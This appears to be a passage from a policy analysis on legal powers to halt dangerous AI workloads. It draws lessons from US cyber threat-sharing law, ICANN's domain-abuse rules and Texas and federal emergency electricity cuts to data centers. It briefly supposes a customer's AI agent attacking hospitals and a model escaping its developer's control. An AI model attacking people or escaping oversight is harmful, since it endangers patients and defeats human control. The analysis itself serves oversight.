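Australia's experience shows that a legislature can impose a suspension duty on cloud companies without driving them away. Amazon had opposed the powers, but in 2025 it announced plans to invest A$20 billion in Australian data centers over five years. However, Amazon may tolerate the powers because it never expects the government to use them, and its view might change after it receives its first direction.

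No one has shown that a minister could understand an AI incident well enough to choose the right machines to stop, or that a provider could stop them without disrupting other customers. No court has had to decide how far the immunity extends. Exercises could test the practical questions. The Secretary can already require cyber security exercises for systems of national significance, a small group of especially important assets, and the 2026 paper would make exercises a standing obligation for them. An exercise could include halting one customer's workload on a minister's order, but a small GPU rental firm is unlikely to be in the group required to run one.

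## Cyber threat sharing in the United States: a safe harbor without a duty

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an American law, protects companies that share information about cyberattacks but does not require them to share it, whereas Australia protects companies that obey an order. The Act is therefore a test of how much legal protection achieves without a duty. Inspectors general, who audit federal departments, have reviewed it every two years, so there are figures for most of its time in force.

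### What the Act protects

The Act authorizes companies to protect computers and data from attack by monitoring their own systems, sharing and receiving threat data, and operating defensive measures. Threat data includes cyber threat indicators, which are details that help others recognize an attack, such as the internet address it came from. Defensive measures include almost any action or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. With written consent, a company may also monitor or defend someone else's systems.

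The protection from lawsuits is narrower than the authorization.

| Activity | Does the Act authorize it? | Does the Act bar lawsuits over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring systems | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures | Yes | Yes, if the company follows the Act's procedures |
| Operating a defensive measure | Yes | No |

The Act's liability section covers defensive measures only when a company shares them. A company that sends others a firewall rule to block an attacker cannot be sued for sending it, but the Act does not bar lawsuits if the company applies the rule itself and cuts off an innocent customer. Halting a workload is much closer to applying the rule than to sending it, so the Act gives compute providers no safe harbor for suspensions.

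A customer could still sue a provider for breach, because the Act preserves existing contracts and terms of service, although the provider could argue in its defense that the Act authorizes defensive measures "notwithstanding any other provision of law". On a company's own systems, the authorization covers measures that protect the company's own rights or property, so it may not cover a cloud company that stops an attack on a hospital, since that mainly protects the hospital. The Act's definition of a defensive measure also excludes actions that harm systems the company does not own, as DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, points out. A colocation landlord that cut the power to a tenant's servers would probably be outside that definition.

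In the hospital example, the hospitals can send the attacking addresses to the cloud company without risking a lawsuit over the disclosure. The Act protects the company when it receives the addresses and when it monitors its own machines to trace the traffic, although the clause on contracts leaves some doubt about the monitoring if the company had promised not to look at customer content. The Act's protection does not extend to isolating the agent.

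The company could also ignore the warning. The Act creates no duty to share information, to warn anyone, or to act on information received, and a company is not liable under it for choosing not to take part. The hospitals might still have a claim under other law.

### Who took part

In March 2016 the Department of Homeland Security launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that companies' and agencies' computers use to exchange threat data in real time. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, now runs it. The figures below come mainly from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), but the 2016 indicator count comes from the 2020 review.

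| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | about 0.2 million |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
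| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The last column adds up three overlapping collections, so it can count the same indicator more than once. The 2020 figure is also doubtful. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace it to source records, partly because CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases.

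Most participants only received data. According to DHS OIG, 2 of the 188 participants contributed any data in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018. Nextgov's *Government Makes Strides Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2020) reported that by June 2019 the contributors were four federal bodies and six others. More than three years after Congress removed the legal risk of sharing, fewer than 4 percent of the organizations connected to the service shared data through it.

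### Why the numbers rose and fell

The legal protection did not change between 2016 and 2024, so it cannot explain the swings in the table. Individual contributors account for most of the changes in volume since 2021. One federal body that had supplied about 9 million indicators left in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Act's protection covers private companies, so it was irrelevant to that decision.

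The recovery in 2024 came from a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and passes on data from its own customers. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal one. Without it, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a little more than in 2023. The safe harbor had been available to this firm for eight years before it joined.

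The number of participants fell 65 percent from its 2020 peak, which DHS OIG attributes mainly to weak recruitment. CISA had no dedicated staff for the program in 2017 or 2018, and the share of her time that its manager spent on it later fell from half to a fifth. In August 2021 the program lost two contractor positions because funding ran out. Understaffing would explain slow growth, but it doesn't fully explain why half the participants left in a single year.

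Poor data probably also discouraged companies from joining. For their 2020 review, the auditors asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators. Eleven said the data lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and only five called the program effective or helpful. Some indicators were false alarms. Participants made similar complaints in the 2022 review, and the auditors warned that unvetted data could lead companies to block harmless traffic, which would be a wrongful halt on a small scale. A company has little reason to join a service that sends it false alarms, even if it can't be sued for taking part. The private participants that responded to the latest review found AIS useful, so opinion may have improved. But only 10 of the 135 organizations the auditors approached gave feedback, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

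Some private organizations were also unwilling to share threat data because it was unclear whether the Act would protect them, according to a finding by inspectors general reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In December 2025, some companies still feared legal trouble, including under antitrust law, according to the Justice Department's review in IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence community's inspector general compiled from seven departmental reviews. The Act expressly says that exchanging threat data for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law, so the companies' lawyers either did not know about the exemption or doubted that it covered enough. A safe harbor for halting AI workloads could have the same problem if it depended on a vague standard such as "good faith"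 with no examples of what would satisfy it.

AIS figures also leave out much of the sharing that the Act protects. IC OIG describes several other channels, including an Energy Department program that collects threat data at the edges of companies' networks, a partnership run by U.S. Cyber Command, and a portal for defense contractors. Companies also exchange data directly with one another. The Act's protection may have encouraged much of this other sharing. The AIS record is therefore evidence that protection does not guarantee participation, but weaker evidence that protection has no effect.

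### The lapse of 2025 and the short extensions

Congress set the Act to expire on September 30, 2025, and did not renew it in time. The protections lapsed for about six weeks, during a federal government shutdown, until Congress extended them to January 30, 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse, which presumably followed that January date. Congress later moved the expiry to the end of September, and then to December 11, 2026, in a temporary funding bill.

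At the start of December, the Act was due to expire within days. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, has insisted that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that a 35-member business coalition, including groups that represent banks and utilities, wants Congress to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill.

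Companies' warnings about a lapse have been fairly general. The IT Nerd (2026), in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, summarized them as a fear that companies would share less about breaches and threats and that real-time intelligence sharing would suffer. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told the same site that "short-term renewals are counterproductive". These companies want the protection renewed, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger. But shortly before the Act expired, CISA's own officials told DHS OIG that they also expected AIS to carry less data if it lapsed. They had no immediate plan to close the service, though they said they would reconsider whether it was worth about $1 million a month.

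It is unclear whether sharing fell during the lapse. The inspectors general's figures stop at the end of 2024, and the Act required their reviews only until September 30, 2025, so there may never be an official count for the lapse unless the extensions also renewed that requirement. Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret. CISA planned to send about two-thirds of its staff home during the shutdown, so companies lost much of their government contact at the same time as their legal protection. Companies may also have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore that protection. A useful study would compare the contributions of private companies with those of federal agencies, which went through the same shutdown but never needed the legal protection, and would exclude the one platform that supplies most of the data.

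The repeated deadlines would be a more serious defect in a safe harbor for halting AI workloads. A company can hold back a threat indicator for a few weeks while its lawyers wait for Congress, but a provider with a dangerous agent on its machines has to decide within minutes whether to halt it, and would need to know that the protection was still in force.

### The 2022 law that makes reporting compulsory

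Congress had already become dissatisfied with voluntary reporting by companies. After major attacks such as those on the software company SolarWinds and the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. The law will require companies in critical sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

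This law requires companies to report incidents and bars lawsuits against them for submitting those reports, though victims can still sue over the incident itself. If a company doesn't report, CISA can demand the information and then issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce. The law sets no fine for a late report.

More than four years later, the duty still binds nobody because CISA has not finished the detailed rules it depends on. In 2024 the department planned to issue them by October 2025, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. CISA missed the statutory deadline and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It sent the final version to the White House on October 1 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). White House officials had not completed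 their review by November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

One reason for the delay is the scale of the duty. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organizations, and the agency had to decide which organizations to include, what they would report, and how the reports would fit with those other regulators already require. A voluntary scheme avoids most of these questions because companies that dislike the terms can stay out. The AIS service opened within three months of the 2015 Act.

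The reporting duty would do little to stop a dangerous agent, even once it takes effect. It applies only to incidents that a company experiences itself, so the hospitals might have to report the attack, but the cloud company probably would not if its own systems were working normally. A report within 72 hours may help CISA warn other hospitals, but it would usually come too late to stop the first attack.

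### Sharing data and halting a customer

Halting a workload differs from sharing threat data mainly in how much the company stands to lose. Software can send an indicator automatically, AIS removes the contributor's name, and the company loses no revenue. A provider that halts a paying customer's workload loses fees and may lose the customer, who will know who was responsible. Protection from lawsuits doesn't replace that income. Few AIS participants shared data even though they had so little to lose, so a safe harbor alone seems unlikely to persuade a reluctant provider to cut off one of its biggest customers.

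However, the comparison may be too pessimistic in other ways. A company that shares an indicator mostly helps strangers and seldom learns whether it made a difference. A provider has stronger reasons to act, because it can expect bad publicity and perhaps claims from the victims if it lets an agent go on attacking hospitals. Lawsuits over sharing were also probably never very likely, since few people would discover that a company had shared an indicator about them, whereas a customer always notices a halt. A safe harbor for halts would therefore remove a larger risk than the 2015 Act does, at least where the provider's contract leaves it exposed to a suit by the customer.

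The Act gives providers express immunity for monitoring and sharing, but not for defensive measures. American providers have still blocked attackers and suspended abusive accounts for more than a decade, which supports the view that contracts are enough for routine abuse by small customers.

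## Domain names: from permission to suspend to a duty to suspend

Until April 2024, companies that register internet domain names could choose whether to suspend abusive customers. Since then, they have been required to act on abuse. The same firms dealt with the same kinds of abuse before and after the change, so it is the closest available test of how a duty to act compares with permission to suspend.

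A registrar sells domain names. A registry runs an extension, such as .com or .top, and keeps the list of names in it. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain-name system, contracts with the registrars and registries that handle generic extensions like these. Its abuse rules do not cover country extensions such as .nl. When a registrar suspends a name, browsers can no longer find the website and email to that name fails, but the server hosting the site keeps running.

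### The old wording and the new

The 2013 contract required registrars to "take reasonable and prompt steps to investigate and respond appropriately" to reports of abuse. Murphy (2023), in *Registries and registrars vote 'Yes' to new DNS abuse rules*, calls this wording vague and barely enforceable. Companies often took it to mean they had to acknowledge a report but not necessarily act on it, according to CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023).

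Under the new clause, a registrar that has "actionable evidence" of DNS abuse must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it. DNS abuse means malware, phishing, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Registries have a lighter duty because they can act themselves or pass the evidence to the registrar.

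This differs from a suspension duty because no authority has to give an order. The registrar must judge the evidence itself, whoever sent it. In the hospital example, a similar rule for compute providers would apply to the cloud company starting at nine o'clock, when the hospitals send in their logs, three hours before the order arrives. The clause gives registrars no immunity if they suspend an innocent customer.

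Evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar reasonably determine that someone is using the domain name for abuse. ICANN's *Advisory* on the clause gives the example of a screenshot of a phishing page with its full address. A registrar can't dismiss a report just because it is incomplete. It has to investigate and should consider what it can reasonably see for itself, such as the customer's account activity.

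ICANN set no deadline for "prompt" action, but its examples suggest what it expects. In one, a five-day-old name hosts only a fake bank login, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In another, a phishing page appears on one franchisee's part of a car dealership's established site. Suspending the name would cut off the company's email and every other franchisee, so within three business days the registrar instead tells the company to remove the page by a set date. ICANN expects faster action when users face imminent harm.

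### A duty the industry wrote for itself

The duty comes from private contracts, not legislation. Registries and registrars proposed it in 2022. *Vote on inclusion of DNS abuse provisions in new ICANN contracts*, by SIDN, the .nl registry, describes this as self-regulation in response to growing government pressure. In EuroDNS's *ICANN's fight against DNS abuse*, one of the registrars' negotiators called the decision "self-inflicted" and explained that the group kept the change narrow to avoid endless discussion. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for the committee that represents governments at ICANN, reports that 80 percent of registries and 94 percent of registrars approved the change.

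ICANN can enforce a private duty because registrars need its accreditation to sell names in .com and other generic extensions. No equivalent body accredits cloud companies, so a similar duty for them would probably need a statute.

### From complaint to loss of accreditation

Anyone can report a domain name to its registrar, and can complain to ICANN if the registrar does nothing. ICANN (2026) closed about 14,000 abuse complaints between July 2025 and June 2026, 97 percent of them as invalid. Without May 2026, which accounted for 6,000 of the invalid complaints, the share would still be about 95 percent. A complaint can be invalid because it falls outside the contract or lacks evidence, even if the domain was harmful.

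Sorting these complaints takes time. In the *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), Leticia Castillo, who leads ICANN's enforcement on abuse, described a group that sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN the same day, before the registrars had time to investigate. ICANN's staff still had to review the complaints.

If a complaint is valid, ICANN first asks the registrar privately what it did and why. It can require a remediation plan, such as training staff or setting up a working process for abuse reports. Most cases end at this stage. If a case does not, ICANN publishes a notice of breach, and a registrar that does not fix the problem can lose its accreditation.

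ICANN first imposed that penalty over DNS abuse in August 2026, more than two years after the duty began. The registrar, Trustname, had marketed itself as "bulletproof". NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) reports that names registered there impersonated banks and a tax agency, and Trustname did nothing for weeks until ICANN stepped in. Trustname received four breach notices in 78 days. ICANN ended its accreditation because it had missed a deadline to fix a breach and had exceeded the limit of three breaches in a year. Another registrar takes over its customers, who keep their names at no extra cost.

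### Enforcement in numbers

ICANN's cumulative counts show steady enforcement. The six-month figures come from ICANN's *Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (2025), and the two-year figures come from *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of an ICANN update by the registrar NiceNIC.

| From April 5, 2024 to | Investigations opened | Abusive domains stopped as a direct result |
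|---|---|---|
| October 5, 2024 | 192 | over 2,700 |
| December 5, 2025 | 463 | over 22,000 |
| April 5, 2026 | nearly 530 | over 25,000 |

ICANN issued two breach notices under the new rules in the first six months and had issued four by December 2025. Its dashboard for July 2026 lists 23 cases that ICANN closed because the registrar had suspended or deactivated the domain name to stop DNS abuse.

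These numbers are tiny compared with reported abuse. The consultancy Interisle counted 23.7 million domains reported for phishing, malware or spam in the year to August 2026, according to Domain Brief's *Neue gTLDs stellen 15 Prozent der Domains*. That count includes country extensions and much spam that the duty doesn't cover. ICANN's figures also leave out everything registrars do without an investigation. Castillo said that one registry changed its systems in response to a breach notice and then dealt with more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months.

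That registry was apparently .top, which is also the best-documented case of a company changing its behavior. Maroofi and Yousefi (2024), in *DNS Abuse Mitigation Strategies*, recorded what happened when their abuse-reporting project, URLAbuse, sent it reports:

- In November and December 2023, before the duty, .top did not respond to several reports.
- On April 18, 2024, two weeks after the duty began, they sent another batch and again got no response. They complained to ICANN on April 24.
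- On May 6 .top replied for the first time, asking for evidence.
- On July 16 ICANN issued a notice of breach. Within five days .top had put an abuse form on its website.
- On July 29 .top suspended 246 names. The same day URLAbuse reported 4,324 more, and by October 5 .top had suspended 4,278 of them.

The new wording alone had no effect for more than three months, and the registry changed its behavior only when it risked losing its contract. This is a single case reported by the complainants, but the dates make another cause unlikely. Even then, the last batch took up to ten weeks, which is far too slow for phishing.

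### Independent measurements

The NetBeacon Institute, which the registry for .org funds, measured the share of malicious domains that someone dealt with within 30 days of a report, both before and after the change. According to *State of the DNS in 2025* (2025), a workshop report from eco, a German internet trade association, that share rose from the mid-80s to over 90 percent by late 2024. SIDN's *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* gives a rise from 84 to 94 percent, which would mean the share nobody dealt with fell from 16 to 6 percent.

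If these figures are roughly right, someone already dealt with about five in six malicious domains when registrars were only permitted to act, and the duty mattered mostly for the rest. But NetBeacon also counts action by hosting companies, which the duty does not bind, so we cannot credit registrars with all of the improvement.

Results on speed are much less encouraging. The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* (2025) followed about 10,000 phishing and malware reports a day from September 2024 to May 2025, and counted a domain as disabled only if the name itself stopped working. The share disabled within 24 hours rose from 13 to 20 percent, and within seven days from 20 to about 55 percent. When a registrar or registry acted, it took nine days on average. Most attacks last a day or less, some only two hours, so many of these suspensions came after the harm.

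The DNS Research Federation started timing when a blocklist (a shared list of suspect addresses) added the page. The registrar may not have received a report by then, so a slow result is not necessarily a breach. All of the data come from after the duty began, so they show improvement while it was in force but not whether results were better than before it.

No study appears to isolate the duty's effect. NetBeacon's comparison has no control group, and reporting of abuse increased over the same months. The EU also began applying its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, in October 2024. ICANN's board has acknowledged that compliance figures alone can't measure the amendments' impact, because they cover only the cases ICANN staff see. ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) proposed to reduce how long reported domains stay active, but as of April 2026 ICANN had not established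 the baseline for that target.

Country-code domains could serve as a control group because the duty doesn't apply to them, although SIDN has introduced similar rules for .nl with similar results. A better study might compare registrars before and after each breach notice, using the same reports and measuring time the same way for all of them.

### Whether abusers moved to lax registrars

If careful registrars suspend more names, criminals have a reason to move to careless ones. Most of the evidence for this shows only where abuse occurs, and little shows that it moved. NetBeacon found that 20 registrars accounted for 80 percent of abuse and that many of them were not among the largest. Interisle found that newer generic extensions hold 15 percent of all domains but 43 percent of reported ones. In .qpon there were 9,900 reported names for every 10,000 registered, compared with 391 in .com.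 Low prices and easy bulk registration could produce the same pattern even if no one had left a stricter registrar.

Michael Hausding of SWITCH, the Swiss registry, said at the eco workshop that European registries share intelligence that helps them recognize criminals as they move between domain extensions. Trustname offered customers who seriously broke its rules the chance to transfer their domain names elsewhere instead of losing them.

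Other evidence suggests that displacement is limited. After .top began suspending names in bulk, it still had 3.6 million reported names in the year to August 2026, second only to .com, so abusers evidently didn't abandon it. Country extensions hold 34 percent of domains but only 19 percent of reported ones, which suggests that abusers haven't moved to them in large numbers to escape ICANN's rules, though the trend over time would be better evidence.

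Some abuse may also be moving beyond registrars' reach. Nearly a third of 29,300 phishing indicators involved hosting platforms, according to CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not*. A registrar cannot suspend one customer's page on such a platform without suspending the platform's whole domain.

ICANN's contract limits displacement because every accredited registrar has the same duty, and one that neglects it can eventually lose its business. Compute providers have no common contract, so a customer that one provider cuts off could rent from another, including one abroad.

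### Objections, and proposals to go further

According to SIDN, before the duty began, registrars and registries worried about the administrative burden, and privacy experts worried about cooperation with the authorities. Others thought the definition of abuse was too narrow. Registrars approved the change almost unanimously, so the burden was presumably tolerable for most of them.

Liability is a more serious objection. At the eco workshop, Robert Schischka of nic.at, the Austrian registry, complained that private companies demand immediate suspensions without accepting liability, which leaves the registry exposed if the suspension is wrong. ICANN's duty does not bind nic.at, but registrars under the duty face the same problem. Schischka described rival Russian criminal gangs that sent fraudulent takedown requests to undermine each other. He considered fully automated decisions unworkable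 unless a trusted party takes on the liability. A statute could address the liability problem by adding immunity to the duty.

Poor evidence makes wrongful suspensions more likely. CleanDNS, which handles abuse reports for registries, told the workshop that only 35 percent of phishing and malware cases came with enough evidence for immediate action, and that 46 percent needed further checks.

Despite these objections, the proposals now before ICANN would mostly tighten the duty. Webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) describes the most advanced, which would require a registrar with evidence against one domain to check every other domain registered by the same customer. The working group hopes to publish its initial report by February 2027. Domain Brief's *Mehr als die Hälfte der gemeldeten Missbrauchsdomains ist mit anderen Domains verbunden* reports that ICANN's researchers found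 at least one related domain for 56.4 percent of reported domains. Their method caught only 4.6 percent of domains earlier than blocklists did, but it used only public data. Registrars might do better because they can also see accounts and payments.

ICANN's policy council has also agreed to consider limits on automated bulk registration by new customers, but has postponed that work. The largest batch Interisle found among the reported names was 11,213 names registered through one registrar within 48 hours in May 2026. Interisle inferred the batch from the timing and could not confirm that a single customer was behind it. If such batches come from single customers, blocking the registrations would probably prevent more harm than suspending the names afterward. To protect customers, NetBeacon has proposed a way for them to challenge mistaken suspensions.

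People disagree about how much weight to give a blocklist entry. A participant on ICANN's DNS abuse PDP mailing list (2026) described treating a domain name as malicious solely because of such an entry as "hearsay". The same question would arise if cloud companies had to act on automated warnings about AI agents.

### How far the analogy holds

A registrar suspends a name by changing its status in a database, and can reverse the change just as easily. One participant in the eco workshop reported automated responses to phishing in under a minute. eco's *topDNS Best Practice Series Part 10* (2025) describes a name that went offline and later came back, possibly because its owner had objected, before the offending page came down. If the registrar was wrong, the owner loses hours or days of web traffic and email. That can be costly but is usually tolerable, so a screenshot can be enough evidence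 to suspend.

A cloud company may also be able to reconnect a large AI service quickly, but it can't undo what happened during the outage. Even a brief halt could do serious harm if hospitals use the service to prioritize emergency patients or banks use it to screen payments.

ICANN's clause takes collateral damage into account, but its approach would work badly for such a service. In the dealership example, the registrar only has to notify the owner, because the owner is also a victim and wants the phishing page gone. Under the same rule, a cloud company might only have to notify the AI developer, which would be useless if the developer could not or would not stop the system.

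The evidence is also harder to check. Anyone with the address can usually view a phishing page, although criminals increasingly hide these pages from investigators. Checking whether a model has escaped its developer's control may require records that only the developer has.

ICANN's final penalty would also be hard to copy. Another registrar can take over Trustname's customers in bulk because a registration is little more than a database record. Nobody could move a large cloud company's workloads that way, so a threat to close the company down would not be very credible.

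The analogy is much closer for a small customer's agent on a machine the provider can isolate. In the hospital example, the hospitals' logs would be the equivalent of the screenshot. The cloud company could disconnect the agent, leave the clinics' appointment system running, and reconnect the agent if the hospitals confirmed they had hired a tester. A duty to act on actionable evidence would suit that case, especially if it also protected the company when the tester proved genuine.

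## Electricity emergencies: paid and compulsory cuts to data centers

American law already lets the authorities cut data centers off from the grid during electricity shortages. A grid operator can order large users to cut their demand or pay those that volunteer. This resembles the choice between requiring compute providers to suspend dangerous AI and giving a safe harbor to those that do so voluntarily. Payment could also make up for lost revenue, which a safe harbor does not cover.

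### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas provided for both paid and compulsory cuts in one statute, Senate Bill 6. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, when developers were asking to connect many large data centers to the state's grid. ERCOT, the organization that runs most of that grid, must keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. If supply runs short and ERCOT has no other options left, it orders firm load shed, in which utilities cut off customers who normally get uninterrupted power. Millions of Texans lost power this way in February 2021, during Winter Storm Uri.

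The final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, provides for one paid and two compulsory ways to reduce large users' demand.

| | Paid reduction | Order to use backup or cut demand | Cut-off during firm load shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Users of at least 75 megawatts that sell reductions to ERCOT | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, with backup for at least half their demand | Sites connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas sites |
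| When ERCOT can use it | When it expects an emergency | After it has used nearly all the services it can buy on the market | When it orders firm load shed |
| Notice | At least 24 hours | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come | None fixed; the utility confers with the customer if feasible |
| Payment to the user | Yes, set by competition | None stated | None stated |

If each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 75 megawatts can power about 50,000 chips. The state's Public Utility Commission can lower the threshold for the backup order if it finds that necessary.

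The equipment rule applies to the sites in the last column. A utility must have a protocol for cutting off such a site, including any equipment needed, before connecting it. This preparedness duty falls mainly on the utility. The statute does not specify the equipment or who pays for it.

A data center ordered to use backup power or cut demand may be able to comply without shutting down any computers. For example, a 100-megawatt data center with 60 megawatts of generators could run them and draw the other 40 megawatts from the grid. But the statute doesn't excuse violations of emissions limits, so a site whose permit allows its diesel generators only a few hours of operation might have to cut its computing instead.

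The paid scheme has stricter entry rules. A company that already cuts its demand when wholesale prices rise cannot join, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for a reduction it would have got anyway. A company that already sells ERCOT a different reliability service cannot join either. Joining the scheme doesn't exempt a data center from the compulsory orders.

These sections set no specific penalty for a data center that refuses an order and give no immunity to one that complies. The missing penalty matters less than it would for a cloud company, because the utility can disconnect the site itself. A colocation landlord whose tenants lose power, however, could need the immunity. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity from lawsuits, so the tenants would probably seek damages from the landlord, which would have to rely on its leases for protection.

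### What the industry gained, and what happened next

The bill's rules on compulsory cuts became less strict in one respect as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft (Texas Legislature, 2025) would have let ERCOT order large users onto backup power during an energy emergency after giving reasonable notice. The House version, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, required ERCOT to exhaust the market services it pays for before giving such an order. The final law kept that condition, but it lets ERCOT start giving notice before an emergency alert begins.

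It is unclear who asked for the market-services condition, though data centers benefit from it. Existing data centers gained more from the coverage rules, which limit both compulsory routes to new or expanded connections.

Utility Dive quoted an assessment that the law would bring "regulatory certainty" to power producers and to data centers that want to locate beside power plants. This is plausible, because a company planning to spend billions of dollars on a site may well accept the risk of rare cuts in return for a clear path to a connection. But the assessment is weak evidence of what data-center companies themselves thought of compulsory curtailment.

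In September 2026 the Public Utility Commission adopted softer connection rules than it had proposed in March. It dropped a nonrefundable connection fee and extended the deadlines for sites to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). Neither change weakened the emergency powers. This fits the view that developers worried more about connection costs than about cut-offs, although they may have had no chance to change powers already set by statute.

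The commission has also had to deal with data centers that disconnect from the grid unexpectedly. Their equipment is sensitive to small voltage disturbances and may switch to backup power automatically. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, about 60 data centers switched almost simultaneously, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. A drop that large can destabilize a grid, just as a shortage can. In July 2026, Texas approved "ride-through" rules, which generally require a site to stay connected through brief disturbances. A member of the commission's staff wrote that the danger grows with each large computing site that connects (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). An official who disconnected a very large data center to stop an AI system would also need to coordinate with the grid operator to avoid destabilizing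 the grid.

Senate Bill 6 has a separate procedure for data centers that share a site with an existing power plant. ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions, which can include cutting demand during certain events. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies. The order also limited the site's participation in demand response programs, which pay users to reduce consumption. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests that the order could become a template for similar sites. If so, compulsory cuts may replace paid ones at some data centers.

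No use of the statute's compulsory cuts had become public by early December 2026. There has been little opportunity to use them, partly because they apply only to recent connections. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that by August the state had paused new data-center connections during an audit ordered by the governor, which ERCOT aimed to finish by December. Texas shows that a legislature can enact both routes together, but offers no evidence yet on which one data centers obey more reliably.

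### The federal orders on backup generators

The federal government has used a temporary power much more often. On October 12, 2026, it announced an emergency order for PJM, the company that runs the grid in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states, mostly in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. Demand was rising while many power plants and transmission lines were due to be out of service for autumn maintenance. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026), PJM could direct backup generators to run from October 13 to 16 as a last resort, before or during the highest level of emergency alert. At that level, utilities may start cutting customers off.

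Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, writes that the order lets a distributor move "large-load customers" to backup power. PJM runs the regional grid and does not deliver power to customers, but it can call on the local distribution companies that do.

The legal basis is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. In an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes", the Secretary of Energy can order whatever generation, delivery or transmission will best meet it. The Secretary can act "with or without notice, hearing, or report", according to the text quoted in PJM's *FPA 202(c) Temporary Connection and Exchange of Facilities during Emergency* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts 39 events since 2000 in which the Department of Energy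 used this power. Using it to order customers to run their own backup generators is apparently new. Secretary Chris Wright announced the policy in a letter to grid operators in January 2026, and seven of them requested orders that winter.

A similar but more detailed order from July, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), requires backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run when PJM directs. It exempts backup for hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control, water treatment and similar critical services. PJM must send the department a list of the generators it used within a day. The order also lets companies recover their costs through electricity rates, so an American data center can be compelled to run its generators and still get paid.

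Companies that comply with a section 202(c) order have one clear legal protection. Since 2015, actions needed to comply have not counted as violations of federal, state or local environmental law, even if the company complied voluntarily. This narrow compliance immunity removes the obstacle that diesel emissions pose in Texas, but it does not stop a tenant from suing its landlord if a generator fails and the tenant's servers go down. The landlord could argue that federal law left it no choice.

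The power also has limits. In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court held the Act covers only a risk to the grid that needs an immediate response from the department itself. A heat wave that is about to cause blackouts fits that description far better than a planned retirement does.

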